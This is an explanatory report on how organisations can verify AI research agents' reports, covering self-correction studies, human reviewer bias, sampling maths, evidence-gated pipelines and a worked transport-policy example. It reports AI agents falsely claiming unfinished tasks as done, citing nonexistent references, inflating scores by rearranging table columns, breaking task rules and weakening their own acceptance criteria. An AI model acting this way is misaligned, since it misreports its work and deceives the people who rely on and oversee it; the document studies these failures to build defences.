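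Models trained for reasoning already correct some of their mistakes as they work, and Tie and colleagues found that extra correction methods helped these models little. An organisation whose research agent runs on such a model should expect a gain closer to this small one than to the 22 points.

Another approach is to have the model reconsider the task instead of criticising its answer. Rahmani, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, had models write down the problem's variables, constraints and structure before trying again. In one test, GPT-4o mini had to combine four numbers to make 24, and 38.8% of its first answers were right. Self-Refine, which has the model criticise its own answer, corrected 11.2% of all the answers but turned 24.5% from right to wrong, so accuracy fell to 25.5%. Restating the task corrected 51.0% and turned 2.0% from right to wrong, which raised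 accuracy to 87.8%. The researchers were testing their own method, and the gains were much smaller with stronger models. On average over five tasks, restating the task improved o3-mini from 73% to 78%, while Self-Refine, which had helped in another comparison, lowered it to 70%.

### Faults that rereading a draft cannot reveal

Revision is the right response when the draft and its sources contain what the agent needs to fix the fault. An agent that wrote "prevents migraines" where its source has "reduces migraines" can correct that sentence and leave the rest alone. Some faults cannot be seen in the draft, and asking for better wording will not fix them.

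A reviewer can't easily tell from a report that the agent missed a source, because a report that covers three treatments reads just as well whether or not a fourth exists. To fill the gap, the agent has to search again and know what to look for. When Sabharwal and colleagues only asked agents to reflect, the agents searched more but their reports hardly improved. When the agents received guidance on gaps in their research, such as a need for the text of laws instead of summaries, scores rose by 8 to 15 points. The score of one report on detecting deepfakes rose from 50 to 79.

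That guidance came from a model that was given each report's scores against an expert's rubric. A reviewer without one would probably help less, so the organisation should give the reviewer the criteria written for the brief and a list of the kinds of source a good report would use.

The agent should add what it finds to the existing report. In the experiment, it rewrote the whole report each time. A second round of guidance lowered the GPT-4.1 version's score by 5 points, and that version kept only 27% of its citations and lost 24% of the criteria it had met. The DeepSeek version gained 4 points, kept 54% of its citations and lost 9% of the criteria it had met.

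Searching again has limits too. A report on the finances of CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, needed quarterly figures from official filings. After receiving guidance, the agent found three missing items, including one of the quarterly figures. But it declared another quarterly figure unavailable, replaced a correct one with a wrong one and dropped a debt it had listed. The report's score fell from 14.0 to 10.1. If a directed search fails to find a document that should exist, a person should try to obtain it.

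**A report can answer the wrong question.** Every claim in it may still match its source, as with the outdated list of board members. A reviewer with the brief might notice, unless it misreads the brief in the same way. One possible check is to give a fresh session only the report, ask what question the report answers, and compare the reply with the brief. None of these studies tested this check on reports.

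If a report answers the wrong question, the agent should restart, because editing would keep a structure and a selection of evidence that suit a different question. *VerifiAgent* (2025) gives some indirect support. On short problems in mathematics, logic and common sense, models that used feedback to solve a problem afresh did better than models that edited their wrong solution. A restarted research agent can reuse any sources that still apply, but it should work from a corrected brief, not the old draft. If the brief can be read either way, the client has to choose one reading before the work restarts.

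**Review can miss errors that the writer and reviewer share.** Both models may have learned the same false statement in training, or may find the same false page. For example, a reviewer that searched for the nonexistent McKinsey report could have found EY Canada's citation of it and taken this as confirmation that the report existed.

Adding reviewers does little to catch such errors. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, together they miss 4%. But if half of the errors each one misses are errors neither can detect, together they miss about 11%, and adding more reviewers with the same blind spot could not bring that below 10%. None of these studies measured how common shared errors are in research reports. Gemini rejected 85% of its own wrong solutions, which shows that a model can often recognise its own mistakes, but it could check those solutions by redoing the mathematics.

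New evidence is more useful here than another reading. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026), a second research agent answers additional questions before the reviewer judges the original answer. This should help when the second agent finds different sources, but not when every source traces back to the same false statement. If the conclusion depends on a claim the agents can trace to only one origin, the organisation should pass that claim to a person who can get evidence the agents can't, for instance by phoning the company concerned.

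## Deciding what people check

Checking a report's 60 claims at five minutes each takes five hours, which may cancel most of the time the agent saved. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates from these figures that if an expert reviews every output, the process can be at most about 3.6 times faster than unaided work, however good the model is. An organisation therefore has to choose what people check, and the choice depends partly on how well people find errors in an agent's work.

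### Which errors people miss

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies that show how it can arise. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology firm who already knew about agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser for a person.

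In the first study, participants saw the agent's plan, a written record of every action, summaries, screenshots and a live view of the browser. They ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Even so, 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did 5 of 10 attempts to collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

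The errors were small but changed the result. In the failed pizza order, the record listed three items and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent never scrolled down to the appetiser section. In six of the aquarium attempts, it couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was using an unofficial website but trusted it anyway.

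The second study showed people tasks the agent had finished and asked whether the answers were right. They identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. People also took longest with the list, at about 525 seconds per answer compared with 390 for the other displays. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

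For the third study, the researchers combined the list with the full record and linked each requirement to the relevant screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when the person spotted a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
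| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants made two more correct judgements out of 48 with the new display. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but rejected two right answers with the old display and none with the new one. They seem to have found errors faster with the new display without finding more of them, and they were more confident about the ones they missed. With so few participants, the time saved could be due to chance.

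One likely reason for the extra confidence is that the researchers based the new display on the agent's own account. If the agent's record wrongly listed a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick beside it. A display for reviewers should therefore show a tick only after an independent check. It may also help if reviewers look up an important figure before seeing the report's version, though none of the three studies tested this.

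### Reviewers who trust the agent too much

A reviewer may also check too little because someone has overstated the agent's reliability. Lijo tested this using a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, instead of people to review briefs that a smaller Claude model had drafted. Each brief gave three figures for each of three companies, and 12 of the 40 briefs (30%) contained one planted error. The reviewer could look up any figure in the companies' filings. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes of work and each error that reached the client counted as 600 minutes.

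When the instructions gave the true error rate of 30%, the reviewer always looked something up and no wrong figure got through. When they gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 9 of the 12 briefs with a wrong figure still had it afterwards (22.5% of all 40 briefs). Warning the reviewer to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the rate unverified but looked nothing up, and 17.5% of the briefs still had an error.

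Reviewers acted sensibly in skipping the lookups, given the false error rate of 3%. Looking up all nine lines takes 27 minutes, while the expected time lost to an error at that rate is only 0.03 × 600 = 18 minutes. At a rate of 30%, the expected loss is 180 minutes. Reviewers who looked up a line exposing the error always corrected it, so the failures came from skipping lookups rather than misreading the results.

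Lijo points out that this isn't direct evidence about people, who seldom work from explicit prices. Lijo also re-analyses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues that provides some related evidence about people. Consultants worked on a business problem chosen to be too hard for GPT-4. Those without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those with GPT-4 and some training in how to prompt it were right 60.0% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. Either too much trust in GPT-4 or the low stakes of an experiment would explain these results.

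An organisation should therefore give its reviewers an error rate measured on its own reports instead of the vendor's figure.

### Consequence, disagreement and random samples

The best reason to have a person check a claim is the harm an error would cause. The expected benefit of a check is the chance that the claim is wrong multiplied by that harm. Dividing this benefit by the time the check takes shows which checks do the most good per minute. The numbers in this table are invented.

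| Claim | Chance it is wrong | Cost if wrong | Time to check | Minutes saved per minute of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cost comparison behind the recommendation | 5% | 2,000 minutes | 20 minutes | 5 |
| A director's name | 5% | 60 minutes | 3 minutes | 1 |
| A founding date in the background section | 5% | 10 minutes | 3 minutes | 0.17 |

The values in the last column apply only if the person always recognises the error. If people recognise only 13 of 24 errors, as in the third user study, the values fall to about 2.7, 0.5 and 0.1, and checking the director's name is no longer worth the time. Some harms, such as a wrong drug dose or a false accusation, can't sensibly be converted into minutes, so a person should check every claim that could cause such harm.

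Disagreement between checks is another reason to involve a person, because at least one check must be wrong. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best system found 71 errors and all of them together found 93, so other systems caught 22 errors that the best one missed. A person who looked only where the systems disagreed would have seen those 22, along with any false alarms, which Litvak did not count.

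Disagreement between checks can't reveal an error that every check misses. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, points out that agreement among versions of one model family is not independent evidence.

Random sampling covers the claims that nobody has flagged. If 5% of claims are wrong, the chance that a random check lands on a sound claim is 0.95, and the chance that 59 checks all do is 0.95⁵⁹. The chance of meeting at least one wrong claim is therefore

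1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.951, or 95%

If a fraction q of claims are wrong, the number of random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong claim is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q), which is roughly 3/q when q is small. It takes 29 checks if 10% of claims are wrong, 149 if 2% are wrong and 299 if 1% are wrong.

These numbers apply to claims drawn from a large pool, such as a month's reports. In a single report with 60 claims, three of them wrong, 38 random checks are enough for about a 95% chance of finding at least one error, because each check leaves fewer claims to choose from. But finding one error doesn't reveal the other two, so a sample is more useful for estimating the error rate across reports than for correcting a single report. If 59 checks from the large pool find no errors, the organisation can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the claims in the pool are wrong. If they find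 three, the best estimate is 5%, but anything from about 1% to 14% is plausible.

People can also look at an error without recognising it. Someone who recognises 13 of every 24 errors has only an 80% chance of finding at least one in 59 checks, and needs 110 checks to reach 95%. People checking the sample should therefore have more time per claim than usual. They should draw claims from many reports, because errors tend to cluster and one bad report could distort the estimate.

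The sample must include claims that passed every automatic check. If those checks accept 2,000 claims and a person finds that two of a random 100 are wrong, then about 40 of the 2,000 are probably wrong. The organisation could not have learned this from disagreements alone.

A team with ten hours a week for checking might start by spending six on claims with serious consequences, two on disagreements and two on the random sample. No study has tested this split, and the team should change it once the sample shows where the errors are.

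### Measuring the people who review

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes how overloaded reviewers can go on approving work at the usual rate with little or no examination, while the institution still appears to outsiders to function. Yet many organisations would point to a log of approvals as evidence that people are checking.

Suppose 10 of 100 reports are faulty. A careful reviewer rejects eight of the faulty reports and two sound ones, while a careless reviewer rejects ten at random, of which one is faulty on average. Both reviewers approve 90 reports and reject 10, so those totals don't show which one was careful.

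Signal detection theory offers a better measure by separating two qualities. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a reviewer distinguishes faulty work from sound work. The criterion, c, is how much evidence of a fault the reviewer needs before rejecting something. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an unrelated study with almost the same title as the one on public services, applies the theory to models that oversee other models' recommendations. The usual formulas are

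d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is another name for recall, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound work that a reviewer rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The careful reviewer has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 2.2%, which gives a d′ of about 2.9. The careless reviewer has a rate of 10% for both, which gives a d′ of 0.

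The two measures also help managers judge whether training has worked. Suppose a reviewer rejects 84% of faulty reports and 16% of sound ones, which gives a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. After a stern warning about errors, the same reviewer rejects 97.7% of faulty reports and 50% of sound ones. The d′ is still 2, but c has fallen to −1. The reviewer has become more suspicious but no better at telling sound reports from faulty ones. A manager who counted only the errors caught would mistake this for an improvement in the reviewer's judgement.

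To calculate either measure, an organisation needs reports whose faults it already knows. It can plant errors in a few drafts, mix them with drafts that an expert has found sound, send them all through the normal queue and remove the errors before release. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator on human review of automated decisions, suggests a similar exercise called "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information. It also advises organisations to log when reviewers challenge or override a decision, and what they considered.

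A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors a reviewer catches. If a reviewer finds 16 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. It makes more sense to judge a team over a year than one person over a month, because the team's results will include more planted errors.

Planted errors may also make reviewers look better than they are. Some are easier to find than natural errors. When Lijo limited the number of lookups, the model reviewers caught 89% of the figures copied from another company, which left a duplicate in the brief as a clue, but only 44% to 67% of each of the other kinds of error. A test made up mostly of copied figures would have overstated their overall accuracy. People also tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, and planting errors makes errors more common. A reviewer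 who suspects a test will probably also read more carefully.

The organisation can reduce these problems by planting only a few errors, copying them from errors that past checks missed, and including some omissions. It should then compare the results with the natural errors that readers report later. Lijo planned this comparison, but the drafting model made no natural errors in 140 briefs.

### What expert judgement adds

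A reviewer can find every fault in a report and still not know which matters most. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. For each question, an agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on running the model. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers by the standards of a leading conference and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

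The agents' final reviews, written by a separate sub-agent that saw only the finished paper, had raised many of the experts' objections. One expert complained that the personality traits under study looked "hand-picked", and the self-review used the same word. The expert recognised that this undermined the paper, but the self-review listed it among many minor points, and the agent gave them all similar weight.

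The experts were also better than the agents at judging how far the papers fell short. The agents' self-reviews mostly gave a "weak reject", which suggests that a little more work might be enough. The agents responded to serious objections by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they should probably have started again. After a few failed attempts to find a useful signal inside a model, one agent concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper on that question, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

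An organisation can use this kind of judgement by asking an expert, before any detailed comments, whether the approach is worth revising at all. The expert should answer early in the work, because both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours.

Two papers are a small sample. The experts had also already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues also note that because both papers were bad, they can't tell whether the AI reviews recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

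An expert who approves a report's method has not shown that another sound method would give the same answer. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing personas analysed the same data and reached opposing conclusions. At least two of three human reviewers found no major methodological error in 31 of the 40 analyses, including some on each side. Agreement between individual reviewers was also low, at 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If an important decision depends on a report, the expert should ask for a second analysis that makes different but reasonable choices.

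### Decisions that stay with a named person

Some decisions should stay with a person because somebody has to answer for the result. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) reserved three such decisions for a person in HLER, the system of economic research agents described earlier. The person chose the research question, approved the method for establishing cause and effect, and decided whether to publish. They settled the question and the method before seeing the final estimates, so an attractive finding could not influence either choice.

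The researchers compared this with a version without human intervention, in which the model also wrote the code to prepare data and calculate results. Three experts, who did not know which version they were assessing, found critical failures in 72 of 100 runs without the restrictions and 16 of 100 with them. A smaller test separated the effects of the human decisions and the fixed code.

| Share of runs that failed | Human decisions | No human decisions |
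|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Fixed code alone reduced failures more than human decisions alone did, but with 20 runs per condition the difference could be due to chance.

The 16% also leaves out papers that a person refused to publish, because the researchers counted a refusal as a success. In the main experiment, 35 of the 100 restricted runs lacked a credible method, so at least 19 of those 35 probably ended in refusal. Much of the improvement may have come from stopping bad papers rather than producing better ones.

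One refused paper claimed to measure how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation, by comparing rural residents with city residents. A statistical test showed that trends in the two groups already differed before the scheme began. Early drafts understated this problem. The model's later reviews treated it as more serious, but a person made the final decision to refuse publication.

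For a research report, a named person should approve the brief and the evidence rule before the agent starts, settle disputes over claims that the conclusion depends on, and release or refuse the final version. That person needs enough time to read the evidence and the authority to say no. Otherwise, they are only someone to blame if the report is wrong. They also need a record of how the agent produced its results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or records of steps needed to reproduce a run. A buyer should ask for such records before making anyone responsible for the output.

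### When lighter checking is enough

Some of the evidence favours less human checking. People in the third user study accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, so another check of that quality may add little. Models can also review better than some experts. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The three AI reviewers' points were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often than those of the top-rated human reviewer. But all three scored higher than the lowest-rated human reviewer on overall quality, and GPT-5.2 also scored higher than the top-rated one. An organisation that can't get a strong expert may do better with a strong model than with a weak or hurried human reviewer.

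Review can also cost more than it is worth. In one of Lijo's tests, which had no planted errors, the model reviewer checked every line of 20 briefs and corrected nothing. Drafting with the smaller model and reviewing with the larger one cost 2.2 times as much as having the larger model write the briefs alone, and took 3.2 times as long. The 140 error-free briefs showed with 95% confidence that the drafting model's error rate was below 2.1%. At the prices in the instructions, a full check is worth its cost only if the error rate is above 4.5% (27/600). Lijo could therefore have safely skipped the review, but only because someone had counted the errors.

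For checks that can stop partway, Lijo derives the error rate below which checking doesn't pay:

q† = κ / (c − R)

Here κ is the average time needed to find an error that is present, c is the loss from an error that escapes, measured in minutes, and R is the time needed to repair an error that the reviewer finds. If these are 5, 600 and 10 minutes, the threshold is 5/590, or 0.85%, and an agent must produce 352 error-free drafts in a row to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below the threshold. If the loss from an escaped error is only 60 minutes, the threshold rises to 10% and 29 error-free drafts are enough. Background notes for internal use could therefore qualify for lighter checking quite soon, while a report on drug doses might never qualify.

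In the same model, a reviewer who follows the rule spends less time checking as the agent improves, so errors keep reaching the released reports at the threshold rate until the agent is good enough to need no checking. Until then, a better agent saves time but doesn't make the reports more accurate. To reduce errors as well, the organisation has to make each check quicker, for example by placing the source passage beside the claim, or check more than the rule requires.

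A clean record applies only to the agent and the kind of question that were checked, and a new model or a change in instructions can invalidate it. The organisation should therefore keep making random checks on reports that no longer get a full review. At five claims a week, it would take 12 weeks to check 59 claims, so after any such change the organisation should check more each week until it has a new estimate.

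## Running the checks as one process

An organisation that has chosen its checks still has to decide their order, who acts on each result and when to stop sending a draft back for revision. Three published projects offer procedures for this, all for computational research, in which an agent writes code, runs it and reports the results. A program can check such work by opening the log or running the code again. The evidence in a report based on documents is harder to test, because nobody can rerun a city's transport policy to see whether the report described its effects correctly. The projects' procedures should apply to such reports better than their measured results do.

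### EviBound: criteria first, evidence afterwards

*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system that accepts an agent's claim to have finished a task only if there are files to prove it. Before any code runs, agents write an acceptance contract. It lists the files the run must produce, the measurements it must record and their permitted ranges, and the run's identifier in MLflow, a program that logs machine learning experiments. Three agents then review the contract at an approval gate, and all three must approve it. They reject contracts with missing fields or placeholders such as "TBD".

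After the run, a verification gate queries MLflow to confirm that the run exists, that it finished and that every required file is there. It also checks the measurements if the contract requires it. A failed task goes back to the step that can fix it. A crashed run needs a code repair, while a missing file may only need to be logged again. If a step still fails after two retries, a person reviews the task.

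Chen compared three conditions on eight short tasks, all with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

| | False claims reported | Tasks verified | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to reflect and self-criticise, no gates | 8 of 8 (100%) | 0 | 24 minutes |
| Verification gate only | 2 of 8 (25%) | 5 or 6 (the paper gives both) | 28 minutes |
| Both gates | 0 of 8 (0%) | 7 | 26 minutes |

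These rates are weaker evidence than they look. Chen defines a false claim as a task marked successful without valid evidence, but the verification gate blocked both tasks counted in the 25% rate, so by that definition verification alone also had a rate of 0%. The approval gate's actual benefit was preventing two wasted runs, but it also blocked a task that the verification-only system had completed. Chen measured the outcome with the same MLflow query that the gate uses, so a score of zero was almost guaranteed.

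One of EviBound's retry rules would be risky for reports. If a measurement falls outside its range, the rule sends the task back for changes to the contract, on the assumption that the criteria were too strict. In one task, the agents had promised eight measurements, and the retry cut the contract to the five that the code could produce. An agent writing a report could drop a difficult requirement in the same way, so only the person who approved the criteria should be able to change them.

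### ResearchLoop: a ledger that controls what the report may claim

*RESEARCHLOOP* (Xia and Wang, 2026) applies the same idea to single claims. A task contract ties each piece of work to a research question and lists the files the agent may change, the output it must produce and the claims it may not make. An evidence object is anything someone can inspect later, such as a log, a source file or an audit result. The claim ledger lists every proposed claim as planned, admitted, blocked, contradicted or forbidden.

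A claim can enter the paper as a finding only if the ledger links it to a research question, a statement of the evidence this kind of claim needs, the evidence itself, a gate's decision and the scope within which the claim holds. If any link is missing, the claim is weakened or blocked. A person writes the evidence requirements, and a program checks whether the files meet them. Blocked claims stay in the ledger with a note of what they lacked.

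Xia and Wang used the system to write their own paper. The paper's central claim, that ResearchLoop reduces unsupported claims, stayed blocked until they had run a controlled study. The ledger then allowed the central claim only for results scored by an automated audit, because no people had judged the claims in the study.

In that study, one model wrote reports on 16 software research tasks, three times each. ResearchLoop lowered the share of unsupported claims by 8.43 percentage points compared with an ordinary prompt, from about 13% to 5%. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and in an earlier test with 225 runs, the evidence gate had no effect. The audit also counted a claim as supported if it referred to a real file, table or figure, even if that item did not show the claim to be true, which favours a system that tells agents to add such references.

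A smaller experiment avoided this problem by using an existing coding test with its own pass marks. An agent using ResearchLoop passed 24 of 50 steps, compared with 7 without it. The difference is large, but it comes from a single run and concerns code.

Xia and Wang keep the ledger outside the agent's conversation, since an agent that controls its own record could rewrite it to match its account of events. *Assay* (2026), a system for software teams, adds further protection by superseding old entries with new ones instead of editing them, and by signing each entry with a key that the agent does not need to see.

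### The Chain-of-Evidence audit

In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues at Google (2026) propose a standard called Chain-of-Evidence, under which every claim must be traceable through a record to its source. They audited 75 papers, 15 from each of five autonomous research systems. The papers covered five computing problems, such as finding the cheapest way to copy data between cloud data centres. They reran each system's code to check the reported score, looked for code that broke the rules of the task, searched academic databases for every reference, and compared the described method with the code.

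| System | Scores reproduced | Papers that broke task rules | References that don't exist | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

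Passing one check is weak evidence that a system will pass the others. DeepScientist's scores nearly always held up when checked, but a fifth of its references did not exist. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of about 1.5 million on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper was otherwise coherent, so a reviewer who read only the text could easily have accepted it.

Meng and colleagues built ScientistOne, the system that came first, and adapted the other four to tasks they weren't designed for. They attribute most of AI Scientist-v2's rule-breaking to this mismatch. People confirmed the failures in the first three columns, but nobody measured how many the audit missed. It did miss some. For example, one ScientistOne paper used code that rearranged a table's columns to inflate its score, but the paper counts as clean because only one of five judge votes flagged it. The reference check also tested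 only whether a source exists, not whether it supports the claim.

ScientistOne's procedure is a useful model for the order of checks. Its writing agent first makes an outline that tags every factual claim with its source in a log entry, score or reference. A program checks the tags, and then a model looks for contradictions and exaggeration. The system revises the outline at most twice, and abandons the run if too few claims have support. It checks the claims again after writing the full text, because turning notes into prose can change what they mean.

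An audit also depends on what the system saved. In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (Luo and colleagues, 2026), auditors were right about hidden faults in method 53.7% of the time when they had only the paper, and 81.5% when they also had records of the work. Guessing would have scored about 50%, since the test set was balanced. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out to audit 188 agent-written reports but excluded 92, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. They classed these as unverifiable instead of wrong, and an organisation's ledger needs the same category.

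### One assignment from brief to release

Suppose a city's transport department wants to know whether to make buses free for residents under 18. A research agent will write a policy report containing 40 claims. The city, the policy report and all the numbers in this example are invented.

A transport analyst writes the criteria, which require the report to estimate the yearly cost, describe what happened in at least three cities that tried the policy, consider effects on traffic and school attendance, and make a recommendation. The head of policy approves the criteria and the evidence rule before the agent starts, and nobody else can change them. The lead agent gives each sub-agent a task contract. For example, the sub-agent studying costs must return each figure with its unit, date and source, and may not draw conclusions about school attendance.

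When the draft is ready, the checks run in this order:

| Check | Who does it | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Completeness | Program | Cut-off text, a missing section, only two cities instead of three |
| 2. References and figures | Program | Sources the agent never opened, totals that don't add up, numbers that differ between summary and body |
| 3. Each claim against its source | A model that sees only the claim and the passage | Unsupported and overstated claims |
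| 4. The whole report | A different model, with the brief, the evidence rule and web search | Outdated sources, ignored evidence, a conclusion that doesn't follow |
| 5. The ten claims behind the recommendation | The analyst | Errors in context or local knowledge |
| 6. Release | The head of policy | A report that is accurate but not good enough to act on |

The checks that take the least effort come first, so that the more demanding ones aren't run on drafts with obvious faults. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes the same order for economic theory, where a claim that fails an early check need not go through a later one. If a quarter of the claims in the first draft are wrong, an analyst who started by checking the ten key claims would find two or three errors, then have to check the replacements as well.

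The third check needs a model only for claims that require interpretation. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system in which a program compares exact values with the source, and a model judges the rest. The system rejects any claim whose source it can't retrieve. For a policy report, it makes more sense to mark such a claim as unverifiable and ask the agent for another source, since a paywalled study may still be right.

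A draft can go back to the writing agent twice. After each revision, the programs run again on the whole report, and the source checker runs on every claim that changed. The analyst takes over if:

- the same fault remains after two revisions
- the agent refuses a correction to one of the ten key claims
- a key source is unavailable, or two good sources still conflict
- a checking model twice fails to return a verdict
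- the brief turns out to have two possible meanings, in which case the head of policy chooses one and the work restarts.

The department records each claim's history in a ledger. This is the entry for one of the ten key claims:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original claim | Free travel raised bus use by under-18s by 30% in the second city |
| Source | That city's annual transport report, with a saved copy and the exact passage |
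| First verdict | Overstated, because the city also opened four new routes that year |
| Checked by | Source checker, with the model's name, version and date |
| Revised claim | Bus use by under-18s rose by 30% in a year when the city ended their fares and opened four routes |
| Second verdict | Supported |
| Human check | Confirmed by the analyst, with name and date |

The ledger should distinguish a correct calculation from a correct figure. The report puts the cost at $4.2 million a year, based on 20,000 young passengers who each pay $210. A program can confirm the multiplication, but the result is still wrong if there are really 30,000 passengers. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (2026) treats verified arithmetic in its own claims ledger as conditional on its inputs.

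### Estimating how many errors escape

Suppose 10 of the draft's 40 claims are wrong. The programs find two of them, a nonexistent reference and a total that doesn't add up. Of the other eight, the source checker finds 75%, and the second model would find 50% if it worked alone. The ten key claims contain a quarter of the remaining errors, and the analyst recognises 80% of the errors in those claims.

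| After | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 2 | 8 |
| Source checker | 6 | 2 |
| Second model | 1 | 1 |
| Analyst | 0.2 | 0.8 |

On average, 0.8 errors per report reach the reader. Nearly all are in the 30 less important claims, because the analyst leaves only 0.05 errors per report in the key claims, or about one error in every 20 reports.

This assumes that every correction works. If one correction in ten leaves the claim wrong, the 9.2 corrections leave another 0.9 errors in the report, more than the checks missed altogether. Running the source checker again on the changed claims would reduce this to about 0.2 if it still finds 75% of errors, for a total of about one error per report.

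The estimate also assumes that the second model is as good at finding errors the source checker missed as at finding other errors. It will probably do worse on those, because both models may overlook the same subtle exaggerations. The next table leaves out failed corrections and changes only this assumption.

| Share of the source checker's misses that the second model finds | Errors that escape per report | Reports with no errors |
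|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 0.8 | 43% |
| 20% | 1.3 | 25% |
| 0% | 1.6 | 17% |

In all three rows, the second model finds half of the eight errors when tested alone. A department that tested each model separately would therefore get the same scores in every row, even though twice as many errors go undetected in the worst one. To see the difference, it has to give both models the same planted errors and count those that neither finds.

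Models often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judge models provided only as much evidence as 2.18 independent ones would. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the test items, or about 51 cases. If their mistakes had been independent, fewer than one such case would have been expected. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judge models provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones.

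Using different models helps only partly. In Song's experiment with planted errors, two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their combined findings, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. The analyst's check and the random samples are therefore still necessary when both models approve a report.

### Turning escapes into new checks

Three months after the report is released, someone at the bus company notices that the cost estimate uses last year's fares. The analyst looks up the claim in the ledger. The figure matched its source, the second model didn't question it, and the analyst had confirmed it from the same outdated fare table. The evidence rule required recent prices, but no check compared the date of the figure with the date in the brief.

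The fix depends on why the error escaped. Here no check covered it, so the department adds a program that flags any price older than the latest fare table. If a check had covered the error but missed it, the department would need to improve that check. If a reviewer had caught the error but the agent had corrected it badly, the problem would be in the revision step, and adding another check wouldn't help.

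Before using the new check, the department should run it on the faulty report and on some past reports that proved sound. If the check flags 30 prices and only one is wrong, it needs a narrower rule. The department should drop checks that find nothing even when someone plants the errors they are meant to catch. Xia and Wang warn that gates can turn into paperwork if they reward the amount of documentation more than careful thought.

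In *Sibyl-AutoResearch*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe a research system that turns recurring failures into new gates, required files or repair tasks. They reviewed its records and found eight clear cases in which a problem changed the system's later behaviour, typically by the next round of work. They don't claim that this improved the research, and didn't compare the system with one that lacked the feature.

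A claim can also become wrong after release. *Assay* marks a claim about software as stale when the code it depends on changes. When the city publishes a new fare table, the transport department could similarly search its ledger for every report that used the old one.

Organisations need to measure again when they change models, even if the new model is better. Suppose a new writing model halves the number of wrong claims from ten to five, and the programs find one. The remaining four are subtler, so the source checker finds only half, and the second model finds a quarter of what is left. That leaves 1.5 wrong claims, which the analyst reduces to 1.2, compared with 0.8 under the old model.

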